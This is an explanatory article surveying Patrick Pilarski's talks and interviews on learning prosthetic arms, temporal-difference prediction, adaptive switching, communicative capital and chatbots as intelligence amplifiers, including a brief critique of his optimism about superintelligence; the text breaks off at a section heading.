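# Patrick Pilarski's public talks and interviews on AI and human-machine intelligence

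## Who Patrick Pilarski is and whom he speaks to

Patrick Pilarski is a Canadian AI researcher and a professor of medicine at the University of Alberta, in Edmonton, who builds artificial limbs that learn from the people wearing them. In *Self-Driving Arm*, a 2017 episode of the podcast Embedded.fm, he described much of his work as "connecting machines to humans". He also wrote the Alberta Plan with the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Michael Bowling, a 2022 research plan for building agents (AI systems that choose their own actions) that learn continually from experience. Since the early 2010s he has spoken about these ideas at science centres, libraries, hospitals and specialist workshops, and on podcasts. In most of these talks he uses prosthetics as an example to make broader claims about how people and learning machines can work together.

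### From diagnostic chips to bionic arms

Pilarski told Edify (2025), an Edmonton magazine, that in the 1990s he was already thinking how cool it would be to build robotics that augment human abilities. Edify traces this interest to science fiction such as William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and to a sports medicine program at his high school in Stony Plain, Alberta. He trained in electrical engineering. His biography, *Patrick M. Pilarski*, lists a bachelor's degree from the University of British Columbia in 2004 and a doctorate from the University of Alberta in 2009. His early research was on rapid tests for cancer and infection, including hand-held diagnostic devices.

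Pilarski turned to prosthetics during his postdoctoral research under Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who later won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. By November 2010 they had results from a control task that used muscle signals. Pilarski (2010) presented these results at a technology conference in Edmonton, in *Reinforcement Learning Artificial Intelligence in Rehabilitation for Adaptive Prostheses*. One collaborator was Michael Rory Dawson, now the lead research engineer at the BLINC (Bionic Limbs for Improved Natural Control) Lab. Pilarski has led the lab since 2014 with Jacqueline Hebert, a physician at Edmonton's Glenrose Rehabilitation Hospital. Some of the people who test its limbs have worked with the lab for more than a decade, including Chris Neilson, who lost an arm in a mining accident and appears in much of the recent press coverage.

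Two other affiliations are relevant to interpreting his views on AI in general. The first is with Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, one of Canada's three national AI institutes, where Pilarski is a fellow and has sat on the board since 2017. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post under the country's national AI strategy, which he has held since 2021, according to CIFAR's *Patrick M. Pilarski*. The second affiliation was with DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. From 2017 to 2023 he was a senior staff research scientist there and co-led its Edmonton office, the company's first research office outside the United Kingdom. He calls himself a co-founder of the office in his biography, while Amii's *Patrick M. Pilarski* credits him and two other Amii researchers with bringing it to the city.

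So for about six years he spoke publicly about AI while working for DeepMind, a leading AI company. He was open about this, at least with professional audiences. In Pilarski (2022), *Limbs that Keep Learning*, a talk to prosthetics specialists, he lists the DeepMind job and his Amii board seat on an early slide under a conflict-of-interest heading, and declares no ties to drug or medical device companies.

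The DeepMind post is over, although CIFAR's page still lists it, along with his old rank of associate professor. The University of Alberta's directory entry, *Patrick Pilarski*, lists him as a full professor who still holds the CIFAR chair and the Amii seat. Amii says he is also a director of Silvacom Holdings and advises the investment committee of the UA Innovation Fund on AI. He is not taking new students. Gallant (2026) reports in *Robotics researchers build on Edmonton's AI legacy* that in August 2026 he was still co-leading BLINC, and that Dawson had started a company out of the lab, Prismecha Robotics, to improve robotic prosthetics. Gallant calls Pilarski Dawson's mentor and names only Dawson as founder.

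These biographies are largely the same text. All three of the longer ones credit him with "some of the first published approaches" to letting users train an arm's control system through reinforcement learning, but they repeat one self-description, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the claim. It is still plausible, because CIFAR's list of his publications includes a 2011 conference paper on exactly that subject, with Sutton and Dawson among the co-authors.

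### An arm with more joints than signals

Most of his talks start from a control problem. The higher an arm amputation, the more joints the prosthesis has to replace and the fewer muscles the person has left to control them. An amputation above the elbow is the clearest case. The wearer keeps the muscles of the upper arm and shoulder but loses those that close the fingers and turn the wrist, which are mainly in the forearm. The prosthesis has to replace the elbow, wrist and hand.

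A myoelectric prosthesis is a motorised artificial limb that its wearer controls with electrical signals from the muscles. Sensors on the skin pick up the small voltages a muscle produces when it tenses. In the simplest arrangement, tensing one muscle moves a joint one way and tensing the opposing muscle moves it back. This controls only one joint at a time, so the wearer has to give a separate signal to switch from, for example, the elbow to the wrist, and another to switch to the hand.

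To pass the salt under this scheme, an example from Edify, the wearer bends the elbow, switches, turns the wrist, switches again and opens the hand, watching the whole time because the arm sends back little feeling. Someone with a biological arm can make all these movements at once while talking to somebody. In slides for a psychology seminar at his university, Pilarski (2017) put the number of manual switches at 5 to 50 for each run through a task, depending on expertise. The ideal is zero. He told Zabjek and Kehler (2018), in *researchers create smart bionic limbs*, that wearers have a robot for an arm and a hard time telling it what to do.

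Surgeons can get more signals by rerouting the nerves that once served the hand into remaining muscles, which creates new places to take a reading. Engineers can also put several sensors around the arm and have software recognise the overall pattern of activity, a technique already on sale when Pilarski gave the 2017 seminar. In *Edmonton's Bionic Man*, Neilson told Urban Affairs how he uses it. He imagines rotating his elbow, which flexes odd muscles in what he calls a "weird pattern", and the system uses that pattern as a switch to move the wrist or the elbow.

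Neither method solves the problem, because the signals change with sweat, tiredness and sensor shifts of a few millimetres. The same intention can also produce one pattern with the arm hanging down and another with it raised, a problem Pilarski's group has published on repeatedly. Software that learned the wearer's patterns in the clinic may therefore misread them at home a few days later. The 2010 slides already included the heading "Changing data & the need for adaptation".

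This is where his general vocabulary comes from, and four terms recur throughout the talks.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to gain more numerical reward over time. For an artificial arm, the reward could come from the wearer, who signals approval when the arm does the right thing, or from a measurement such as how close the hand came to its target. Nobody has to specify the correct movement in advance.

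*Continual learning* is learning that continues while a system is in use, instead of stopping when training ends. Pilarski described it plainly in Amii's coverage of an international prosthetics contest in 2024, saying that the device should "adapt and improve to what the person needs". People usually contrast it with a *pre-trained model*, which has learned from a large stored dataset before anyone uses it. Today's chatbots rest on such models. An arm could combine the two by starting from a pre-trained model and then continuing to adjust to its owner, but they are easily confused when people talk loosely about limbs that "learn". Pilarski told Urban Affairs that Neilson customises his arm by showing it the patterns he wants. Neilson is teaching the arm through machine learning, but this counts as continual learning only if the arm keeps adjusting after the lesson.

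*Intelligence amplification* is the use of one intelligence, human or machine, to increase what another can achieve. Pilarski wants a prosthesis to do more than make an arm more effective, as a hammer does. He told Amii in 2022 that "the tool should also learn about the person". One of his lab's answers to the switching problem is adaptive switching, which the BLINC Lab's *AI Applied to Transforming the Science and Art of Prosthetic Restoration* lists among its main methods. The arm predicts which function its wearer will want next and offers that one first. If it predicts well, the wearer can reach the right joint with fewer signals, using the same muscles and sensors, because the arm has learned about its user. In 2025 he told Edify that "we can now think about our prostheses as collaborators in living lives".

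"Collaborator" is a strong word for a device that reorders a menu. Whether it is a useful description or mainly an appealing one depends on how much such predictions help real wearers, which cannot be judged from the control problem alone. The control problem does explain why Pilarski turned to the idea, since a person who can send only a few signals gains more from a machine that predicts what they mean than from one with another motor.

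### Two decades of audiences

The *Selected Talks* list on Pilarski's website has 56 entries, from July 2003 to June 2024. He spoke to lay audiences almost from the beginning. In 2005 he introduced nanotechnology to a high school in Peace River, Alberta, and in 2007 he explained chip-sized medical laboratories to the province's operating room nurses. In 2010, reinforcement learning and prostheses replaced diagnostics in the titles of his talks. That June he also sat on a panel called "Off-loading Intelligence: When Machines Decide".

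His TEDxEdmonton talk of June 9, 2012 set the pattern for much of what followed. The slides for *Towards intelligent artificial limbs and other miraculous thinking machines* (2012) consist mostly of blocks of repeated keywords, which change during the talk. The first block, on artificial limbs, has "restore" and "function". The second, on intelligent limbs, adds "adapt", "learn" and "improve". The keywords for tomorrow's devices are "augment", "extend", "faster" and "stronger". He then shows a slide of other thinking machines, which lists phone and email, memory, vehicle, an extra limb and telepresence. In one short talk, he went from restoring lost function to adding abilities nobody had. The medical case is easy to accept, and it makes listeners somewhat more receptive to enhancement, even though enhancement needs a separate argument.

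In 2014, Pilarski spoke to rehabilitation specialists about arm control in Hong Kong and, with the physician K. Ming Chan, in Nagoya. His scope widened again that October with "Automating Life: the automated past, present, and future of human life on earth", at Edmonton's science centre. In April 2015 he presented "Solving Artificial Intelligence (AI) with help from Intelligence Amplification (IA)" to reinforcement learning researchers in Barbados, at one of a series of workshops he had been attending since 2010. As the title suggests, he was proposing that work on making humans more capable could help to solve AI, the reverse of the common expectation that better AI will make humans more capable.

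From 2016 he adapted the material for several audiences at once. He gave student developers "Machine Learning (and why you should care)" and, a year later, "Reinforcement Learning (without the math)". At an IMAX theatre he presented "Smart Parts and Better Bionic Bodies". He is also a published poet, which may help explain his playful titles, including one from a 2019 summer school that ends "Please Stay Awake on the Last Day". To researchers he spoke about communicative capital, the store of learned predictions that lets a person and a machine understand each other with fewer signals. He regularly addressed clinicians throughout, including prosthetists in Las Vegas in 2017 and rehabilitation doctors in Whitehorse in 2018. By October 2020, when he spoke at his own department's medical grand rounds, his topic had widened from prosthetic limbs to AI in medicine as a whole, and he started from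 definitions.

The latest entries go further in that direction. In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, he asked a meeting of educators how AI might change education. He lectured at the Jasper Dark Sky Festival that October, and early in 2024 he gave a three-part series at the public library in Sherwood Park, just outside Edmonton. The first day was an introduction to AI, the second was "Super-Powered Chatbots", and only the third was "Becoming Bionic". He had become a guide to AI in general for local audiences, including pre-trained systems quite unlike the machines he builds, which learn from one wearer at a time. He has credentials for that, DeepMind among them, but his experience with prostheses supports his remarks about prostheses more than his remarks about chatbots.

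The list stops after June 2024. His public statements in 2025 and 2026 come from interviews and press reports: an Amii podcast in January 2025, university news items the same month, the Edify profile that May, and his conversation with Gallant at the Edmonton robotics conference in August 2026. In that conversation, he spoke about robotics in general and a "rising water line of AI capability" that makes the basic parts of a robot easier to design.

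### What survives of the talks

The list is titled as a selection, and it omits at least one talk, an October 2017 campus lecture that the University of Alberta's *speaker series open house* (2017) advertised. Slightly more than half of the entries come with slides, and one, TEDxEdmonton, has a link marked as video. The rest give only titles, dates and places. A title is fair evidence of what he thought an audience wanted to hear about but poor evidence of what he told them, and slides are only somewhat better. The slides from Jasper, Pilarski (2023), include a joke from a musical about a supervillain, a wrist that extends like Inspector Gadget's, and links to video clips, but he explained aloud how these fit together. Slides also leave out the qualifications a careful speaker adds aloud, so it would be unfair to read a bare keyword like "stronger" as a forecast.

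Interviews are therefore the best source for his reasoning, but they have a different weakness. Amii, which he helps to govern, published several of the fullest ones. In Amii's *ai transforming prosthetic limbs*, the interviewer, Alona Fyshe, is also a fellow of the institute, and the editors trimmed the transcript for length and clarity. These ties gave Amii's interviewers little reason to press him on, say, how many people use an adaptive arm at home, but neither the ties nor the editing makes his words unreliable as a statement of his views.

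The boldest statements in press coverage of Pilarski's work are often not his. Edify's writer described BLINC's limbs as "intuitively adapting to the rhythms of life", while Pilarski warned in the same article about technologists who build "solutions looking for problems". When Urban Affairs visited the lab after the 2024 contest, Mark Korthuis, who runs the hospital foundation that helps pay for the research, predicted that such arms could be on the market within five years.

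## The 2017 Embedded interview and later lectures: answering fears of intelligent machines

Pilarski answered the common fears about learning machines at length in Embedded's *187*, the "Self-Driving Arm" episode. Metacast's *187* (2017), a directory entry, dates the episode to February 15, 2017, which fits his remark that the Cybathlon, a Swiss contest for users of assistive devices, had taken place the previous October. Metacast's *187* (2019) lists a rerun in May 2019. The hosts, Elecia and Christopher White, were friendly and made many of the jokes, but they also asked about cost, privacy and robot overlords. They introduced him by his university and Amii posts and did not mention DeepMind, where he started work in 2017.

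### Toasters and general intelligence

Asked which term he preferred, Pilarski said that "artificial intelligence is often the wrong word" because people apply it both to a clever control system in a toaster or robot vacuum cleaner and to a machine with general intelligence, and then argue about whether the toaster threatens their existence. He also disliked that the term makes intelligence sound like something a machine either has or lacks, since he sees it as varying in degree and kind. In his view, a thermostat has a little intelligence and a self-driving car has another kind. He thought one could argue that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has some too.

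He also distinguished intelligence from learning. A quiz-playing machine whose facts all came from human experts might seem very intelligent without having learned anything. A thermostat that adapts to a household does learn, but it can't answer a question such as where Siberia is.

Pilarski's own term was "machine intelligence", which was also in the title of his research chair at the time. He divided it into representation, prediction and control. Representation is how the machine perceives the world. For a robotic arm, this means turning muscle voltages and joint positions into something its software can use. Prediction is how the machine builds up knowledge. This is unusual because most people think of knowledge as stored facts. On Pilarski's account, an arm knows a stove is hot if it expects a certain heat reading when the hand moves closer. Control is using that knowledge to change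 behaviour and reach a goal.

Pilarski's 2024 library slides still divide intelligence into perception, knowledge and action, with "prediction" in brackets after "knowledge". But by then he had changed his terminology and was advertising his talks as being about artificial intelligence, presumably because his audiences knew that term.

The toaster complaint is a fair criticism of loose talk, but it only answers fears about very simple machines, and the gap he described between existing systems and general intelligence has since narrowed. In 2017 he said that even a good translation system wasn't general, since nobody could put it in a Roomba and have it make toast and then write a dissertation on ancient Chinese poetry. He said that kind of generality was another step up the ladder, or maybe two. Six years later, his slides for teachers quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could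 reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence.

### A good team and a trained puppy

Christopher White suggested the phrase "self-driving arm", and Pilarski liked it. The wearer gives a high-level command and the arm fills in details that the sensors can't pick up, such as how the fingers should coordinate to play a phrase on the piano. Pilarski then brought up people's fear that such an arm will control them or do things they don't want, using Doctor Octopus, the Spider-Man villain with mechanical arms, as his example. He answered that a good sports team works together so smoothly that nobody seems to be controlling anybody. He said the chance of an arm controlling its wearer was "very, very low", and that his lab had a "no Doc Ock rule", which allows one or two extra body parts but excludes anyone who puts on four.

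Pilarski gave no argument for his estimate of "very, very low", but his description of the prostheses of the day supports it. They ran on small, old chips that stored no data, and a typical robotic hand could only open and close. The estimate is harder to apply to some of the lab's projects. One student wanted a detached hand that could crawl across the room to fetch things. Others were working on "prosthetic falconry", in which a quadcopter with a hand flies off, picks something up and brings it back. Pilarski granted that a device like this would be "pretty autonomous".

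Pilarski's team comparison also applied only if the designers had "done everything right". It describes the arm he hopes to create through training. In reinforcement learning, he said, people train body parts "like you'd train a puppy". One of his students was rewarding or punishing a robotic arm according to how closely it matched the movements of a healthy biological arm. The arm is trained to collect as much reward as it can over an extended future, so a movement that brings reward later can be better than one that brings reward now.

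Training lets people change how an arm behaves after it leaves the factory, but it also makes the choice of reward very important. Elecia White touched on this problem when she pointed out that, in chopping vegetables, one hand cuts while the other holds. An arm rewarded only for copying the other hand would learn to copy it even when the wearer needed something else. Pilarski replied that most of the lab's work starts from particular everyday tasks and tests the arm on tasks that clinicians know are important, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

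### Predicting surprise

A prosthetic arm is much more likely to be dangerous because it guesses wrong at a bad moment than because it is hostile. Pilarski gave the example of a prosthetic forearm his lab was building, which extends like a telescope. Reaching down for a distant cup of tea looks to the arm much like reaching out to shake hands. Extending helps the user get the tea, but during a handshake it would make the arm punch somebody in the groin.

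His solution was an arm that predicts its own errors. The arm first learns to predict a signal, such as the load on its elbow, through temporal difference learning, which improves a prediction by comparing it with what happens next and with the next prediction. When the load is very different from the prediction, the software records this as surprise. Surprise is also a signal, so the arm can learn to predict it too. When it predicts an error soon, the software can leave more of the movement to the wearer.

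In the lab, people shook the robot's hand unexpectedly, hung weights from it or bumped it from below. Pilarski said that after a while it began to predict that it would be wrong in those situations, although it could not predict how. He called the work "very rudimentary". The arm learns these forecasts from past surprises, so it could not predict the first accident of a new kind. When Elecia White asked whether he was making anxious robots, he said maybe, and compared it to being more careful in a dark alley in a strange city than at home with Netflix.

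His group had already written about part of the idea. In the position paper *Introspective Agents*, Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016) argued that machines in changing environments must be able to evaluate their knowledge from their own experience. They proposed confidence measures for general value functions, which are learned predictions of the future total of any chosen signal. A paper on "predictions of surprise" by Johannes Günther, Pilarski and three others followed in *Proceedings of the AAAI Fall Symposium on Reasoning and Learning* (Wray, Shah and colleagues, 2018). Pilarski says in *New Ideas and Algorithms for Real-time, Real-world Machine Learning* that this work found ways for such a machine to measure and predict its own surprise. His summary does not mention a prosthetic arm that gave its wearer more control as a result.

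The 2020 follow-up, *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta* (Günther, Ady and colleagues, 2020), addressed the related problem of how an arm might notice that its sensors have failed. It studied the learning rate, which sets how far each new error shifts a prediction. Engineers usually choose this rate by hand and leave it fixed. The method in the title, TIDBD, gives every input feature its own rate and keeps adjusting it, raising the rate for features that help the prediction and lowering it for those that don't. Pilarski had told Embedded about work of this kind in 2017, when he said the lab was developing ways to "dial down the gains" on unhelpful signals.

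The team recorded 30 minutes of data from the Modular Prosthetic Limb, an advanced robotic arm with 26 joints and 108 sensor readings. The arm rested for five minutes and then moved for five, three times over, repeating a pattern that the researchers had programmed with a data glove. The software learned 108 predictions, one for each sensor. Each prediction was an estimate of a weighted sum of future readings:

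G = C₁ + 0.9 C₂ + 0.81 C₃ + …

Here C₁ is the next reading, C₂ the one after it, and so on. Because the weights shrink, the prediction covers about the next ten readings, or 2.65 seconds. This timescale suits a slow bend of the elbow better than a quick grasp.

With all sensors working, TIDBD did about as well as ordinary temporal difference learning, with a slightly higher average error. But the researchers had chosen the ordinary version's learning rates after trying many values on the same recording, an advantage it could not have in daily life. One of the arm's load sensors also unexpectedly began to drift during the third rest period, and the errors rose again because the software had never seen that pattern.

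The researchers then replaced the signals from the four elbow sensors with artificial noise. When they imitated stuck sensors with a nearly constant signal, the largest learning rates rose from 0.00255 to about 0.005. Strong random noise, which imitated broken sensors, lowered the average rate for the elbow sensors from 0.00065 to 0.00037. TIDBD also limited the damage from the broken sensors, with an error on the other 104 sensors about 2.5 times lower than the ordinary method's. Changes in learning rates could therefore help an arm detect a fault and distinguish one kind from another.

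Nobody was wearing the arm, however, and the researchers compared the learning rates afterwards instead of testing an alarm. They don't report how often false alarms would occur or how long detection would take. Updating all the predictions took 0.28 seconds, slightly longer than the average 0.265 seconds between readings, although Günther and colleagues consider this fast enough for a prosthesis. Most importantly, noticing a bad sensor is different from expecting to be wrong and holding back. The faults were in simulated sensor signals, although Pilarski describes the experiment as detecting faulty "actuators", meaning motors.

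So the most reassuring part of his answer, that the arm acts less on its own when it predicts trouble, has the least published support here. A forecast of surprise must also be useful, not just accurate. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski later examined how to judge a machine's predictions by how useful they are, which is closer to what a wearer cares about than average error.

### What wearers complained about

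Pilarski said that people who used robotic arms had other worries, chiefly that the arms were hard to control and unreliable. After some sweat or fatigue, an arm would start "fritzing out", and the wearer would go back to a cable-driven hook. He said that a large share of people rejected their myoelectric arms, though he gave no figure, and that a device costing the health system perhaps $100,000 could end up in a closet. Cable-driven arms responded quickly, and a wearer who tapped a table could feel it through the arm.

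Weight and appearance also came up often. Some wearers rolled up their sleeves to show off carbon fibre, or had the arm airbrushed like a hockey goalie's mask. Others wanted nobody to notice. They might accept the lack of function and choose a sculpted arm that doesn't move, with painted moles and added hair to match their other arm. Pilarski called this a "totally valid choice".

Pilarski had seldom heard anyone raise concerns about privacy. He put this down to the limited computing power and connectivity of prostheses, most of which did not connect to other devices. A few newer hands could connect to a phone, and some suppliers sold small radio tags to place around the house, so that the hand would form a cup-holding grip near the coffee maker.

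But elsewhere in the interview he suggested adding links to the wearer's calendar and phone, cameras in the palm and even a camera on the wearer's hat, which would let the arm detect whether its owner was at home or out for a walk. Such an arm would record a good deal of its owner's life, and of other people's. His explanation for the silence about privacy was reasonable for the arms of 2017 but would not hold for the arms he hoped to build.

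### Chatbots as amplifiers

After ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, Pilarski's lectures turned to what people might do with it. *Artificial Intelligence is Changing the World* (Pilarski, 2023), the slides for his May 2023 talk to educators, begins with AI systems for games, chemistry, law and art, and calls them all "specialized AI tools". It then covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He credits them with vast knowledge and conversation that people can't tell from a human's, but adds in a footnote that they "still make stuff up all the time… just like we do".

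He gave the teachers both sides of the argument about how impressive this was. One slide cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Another quotes the writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a lossy copy. Pilarski commented that blurry JPEGs "are pretty good at tests".

His main advice was to think of AI tools as amplifiers of the abilities students and teachers already have. He borrowed the idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who wrote in 1956 that a device which helps people choose among many options amplifies intellect. Pilarski saw a chance to offer students highly personalised teaching and more control, in any language and at any income. He also suggested that schools might concentrate on broader skills, such as asking the right questions, combining tools, checking information and managing disinformation.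 On other slides he raised questions, such as whether traditional education might become a fallback plan and whether all exams would become open-book.

The amplifier idea works well as classroom advice, because a chatbot that invents some of its answers is less useful to a student who can't check them. But the idea is in tension with the promise of greater equity. If a tool multiplies what people can already do, it may widen the gap between strong and weak students unless the weak ones get extra help. The slides offer no evidence on whether this happens.

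Early in 2024 he reworked the talk for the public library in Sherwood Park. *Super-Powered Chatbots* (Pilarski, 2024) includes advice for workers and managers as well as students and teachers, and extends the question about power in the classroom to the workplace. He removed the slide about traditional education as a fallback plan and added ChatDev, a system in which AI agents take the roles of a software company and produce code and user manuals. Whether a tool amplifies or replaces a worker's abilities depends partly on the employer, which the slides don't discuss.

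### Becoming bionic

The third library lecture, *Becoming Bionic*, returned to the body and reused much of *How to Train Your (Bionic) Body Parts*, Pilarski's October 2023 talk at the Jasper Dark Sky Festival. In the Jasper talk, he asked whether engineers can still design everything that connects a person to a machine, and suggested training instead. Both talks included a live demonstration of a robot, Wrystlebot. For the library, Pilarski added his scheme of perception, knowledge and action, and wrote that a machine can learn and continually improve all three.

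Both sets of slides cover the problems with bionic limbs. They reproduce the headline of a 2022 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, in which Britt Young criticised the industry for building complicated, costly and often impractical hands. They also distinguish devices in daily use from those still in research, such as a robotic arm that a woman controlled through a brain implant to feed herself.

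Pilarski ended both talks more boldly, telling the audiences that they were "already becoming bionic" and that there were "no take-backsies" on tools, because tool use is too old and powerful an amplifier of intelligence to give up. He had used a version of this line with the teachers. It is persuasive as history, since few people would give up writing. But people can still refuse a particular tool, as his own account of prosthetic arms left in closets shows.

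### From a worn arm to superintelligence

In the last minutes of the 2017 interview, Elecia White asked how people would learn to trust their "robotic overlords". Pilarski answered "Don't panic", quoting Douglas Adams. He treats his puppy well, with long walks, treats and a new couch. He hoped that a superintelligence, a machine much smarter than people, would do the same for him and pay for Netflix. He expected respect and compassion to grow with intelligence. Christopher White said he was not sure he appreciated that future.

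The answer was playful, but Pilarski chose it as his final thought. He had earlier compared the machine to a puppy that people give treats, and here he made people the puppy. Even a well-loved puppy has no say in where it lives, and losing that kind of say is a large part of what worries people about superintelligence.

Pilarski gave no reason why a smarter machine should be kinder. His 2023 and 2024 slides use AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. That definition provides no reason either, because it doesn't specify which goals. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a better learner gets more of whatever reward its designers chose, so if they chose badly, greater skill makes the result worse.

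The case for the arm cannot fill that gap either, because an arm has one wearer, who can see what it is doing and take it off. Auto-GPT, an experimental program that Pilarski showed to both the teachers and the library audience, used GPT-4 to pursue whatever goal a user set, with internet access, long-term memory and connections to other software. Its actions could affect people who had never heard of it, and its user might not see those actions until later.

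An agent of this sort could also benefit from predicting its own surprise, since it could stop and ask for help when it expected to be wrong. This guards against mistaken predictions but not harmful goals, because an agent that correctly predicted the consequences of pursuing a harmful goal would not be surprised by them.

Pilarski told Embedded he wasn't worried about superintelligence, but he did not discuss regulation. The slides for his 2023 and 2024 talks do not mention human extinction, AI regulation or a pause in AI development. The slides alone don't show what he thinks about these subjects or how he answered any audience questions about them.

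## The 2023 Upper Bound interview: how a person and a machine can extend each other's abilities

In 2023 the AI news site Unite.AI interviewed Pilarski at Upper Bound, Amii's annual AI conference in Edmonton. He had answered questions about robot overlords in 2017, but this interview was about how a person and a learning machine can make each other more capable. His first example was about 3,000 years old.

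### The Cairo Toe

The Cairo Toe is a wooden big toe that archaeologists found in a plundered tomb near Luxor. It belonged to a priest's daughter. It could move, and a sturdy strap held it on. According to the University of Basel's *A Wooden Toe* (2017), researchers used microscopes, X-rays and computed tomography to show that it had been refitted to her foot several times.

Pilarski is interested in the refitting. People have been adapting tools to bodies for about 3,000 years, and he told Unite.AI that a tool that adapts itself is new. He had shown the toe to prosthetics specialists in August 2022, and his slides presented the two ideas separately. He expected everyone to agree that prostheses work better when somebody shapes them to the individual, but he marked as possibly controversial the statement that a device should keep adapting after it leaves the clinic.

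Prosthetic arms that learn are not entirely new, since commercial arms already learn their wearers' muscle patterns in a training session. Only continual learning is newer. The owner of a prosthetic toe knows when a craftsman has refitted it, but the wearer of an arm that adjusts itself many times a second isn't notified of each change.

### Learning from the next prediction

Much of the lab's work on self-adapting arms relies on temporal difference learning. As in the sensor-fault experiment, the arm predicts a weighted total of future readings. It can't wait for all of them before checking the prediction, so it checks against the next moment instead:

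error = signal + discount × next prediction − current prediction

Take an invented case in which the signal is grip force. The discount, which sets how quickly later readings lose weight, is 0.9, and the current prediction is 10. If the force stayed at 1 forever, the total would be exactly 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), so the arm is in effect expecting a steady light grip. Then the hand starts to close around a jar. The next reading is still 1, but from its new position the arm predicts 12:

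error = 1 + 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 1.8

The arm's prediction was too low. It moves only a fraction of the way to 11.8, because the 12 is also an estimate. This fraction is called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for the earlier position becomes 10 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 10.18. After many repetitions, the arm predicts the tighter grip earlier and earlier in the movement. Nobody has to label the data, because the arm corrects each prediction using data from the next moment.

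An engineer defines a general value function by choosing the signal, the discount and the behavior that the prediction assumes. The signal can be reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, or anything else. For example, "Will the wearer move the elbow soon?" becomes a general value function if the signal is 1 while the elbow moves and 0 while it is still. The predictions of surprise that Pilarski described on Embedded use the same method.

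### Two pathways and a shared store

Pilarski's 2022 slides describe two pathways between a person and a prosthesis. The control pathway carries the person's intentions to the device, usually as muscle signals. The feedback pathway carries information back through touch, sound or sight. Both carry limited information, but a person and a machine can build up communicative capital by learning to get more out of each signal.

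The idea predates the interview. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017) described the person as a "director" and the machine as an "assistant". Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, including Pilarski and Sutton, made the full argument in *Communicative capital* (2022). They define communicative capital as a resource that a person and a machine build up over time, and that eventually lets them perform tasks at a greater capacity than either could alone. It can consist of knowledge, conventions, beliefs or predictions, and each partner stores part of it. At least one partner must be able to adapt.

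Mathewson and colleagues define agency as the ability to have, seek and achieve goals. A fixed controller that turns muscle voltage into motor speed has very little. A machine has more if it adapts, more still if it pursues a goal such as reward, and even more if it models its partner as something that adapts or has its own goals. The pair's combined agency limits how well they can perform, and their communicative capital determines how close they get to that limit. Mathewson and colleagues give the example of a guide dog and its owner, who both need training and have to learn each other's habits. The dog must also be able to disobey an instruction when it perceives danger.

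The definition is fairly easy to satisfy. Even someone with an ordinary hook meets it, because the two together can do more than either alone. Comparing a learning arm with the same arm with its learning turned off would be more informative. The scheme also doesn't specify how to measure agency and capacity, so it gives no figure that an experiment could contradict. Mathewson and colleagues do acknowledge that partners can interfere with each other and do worse together, and they cite earlier work in which a machine with more agency required more mental effort from its user. They also write that researchers still have to test whether such partnerships make tasks faster, easier and safer.

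### Ashby's amplifier

Pilarski also told Unite.AI that amplifying intelligence means amplifying the power to select, an idea from Ashby that he used with the teachers as well. The idea appears in the last pages of Ashby's 1956 introduction to cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), which the interview misdates. Ashby reasoned that solving a problem is largely a matter of picking the right item from a set of possibilities, as when a child in an intelligence test has to find the right word for an object. He argued that if intellectual power is the power to select well, and machines can amplify selection, then they can amplify intellect. He described his closing chapters as somewhat speculative.

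Ashby's account of amplifiers is more useful here than his conclusion. When a crane driver moves a lever to lift a locomotive, the fuel supplies the energy. Every amplifier draws on a reservoir of this kind, and Ashby thought that amplifiers of selection do too. Suppose keeping a water bath at a fixed temperature takes 100 corrections a day. Over a year that makes 36,500 choices between warmer and cooler, each worth one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If building a thermostat takes choices worth 1,000 bits, the owner gets about 36 bits of selection for each bit used to build it. The extra selection comes from the surroundings, because the thermostat reads the temperature directly. The gain also depends on repetition, since nobody would build a thermostat for one correction.

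A prosthesis that reorders its own menu amplifies selection in this literal sense. The wearer gives one signal, and the arm does much of the selecting, using its sensors and its record of past movements.

### Adaptive switching, step by step

The menu of joints on a switched arm normally has a fixed order, so each change of joint can mean passing several that the wearer doesn't want. Adaptive switching changes the order as the arm moves. The version that Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski (2016), in *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch*, described for a robotic arm with five joints works like this:

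1. Twenty times a second, the software reads the position and speed of every joint and the load on the gripper.
2. It updates five general value functions, one for each joint, whose signal is 1 while that joint moves and 0 otherwise. With a discount of 0.9, each looks about half a second ahead.
3. It sorts the joints by their predictions, highest first.
4. When the wearer gives the switching signal, the arm offers the joint at the top. The wearer accepts by moving it, or signals again for the next one.
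5. Whichever joint the wearer moves becomes new data for the predictions.

The wearer can override the machine in the fourth step. They decide when to switch, can skip any suggestion, and control all of the arm's movement, so a bad prediction means they have to send extra signals, but it doesn't make the arm move.

Edwards, Dawson and colleagues (2016) compared a learning menu with a fixed one in *Application of real-time machine learning to myoelectric prosthesis control*. One person with an amputation and one without used a robotic arm for a simple task, and three able-bodied people used one for a more complex task. Over three trials, the learning menu significantly reduced both the number of switches and the total switching time on both tasks. In *Adaptive and Autonomous Switching* (2016), a master's thesis that Pilarski and Hebert supervised, Edwards adds that experienced users of myoelectric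 arms benefited most.

The BLINC Lab describes these methods as "arguably" the first continual machine learning studied during use by a person with an amputation. That may well be right, but the claim rests on one such person in the case series. Five people are enough to show that a learning menu can save switches on a repeated task, but too few to show how much a typical wearer would gain. Three trials also can't show whether the gain lasts through months of ordinary use.

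### When the arm switches first

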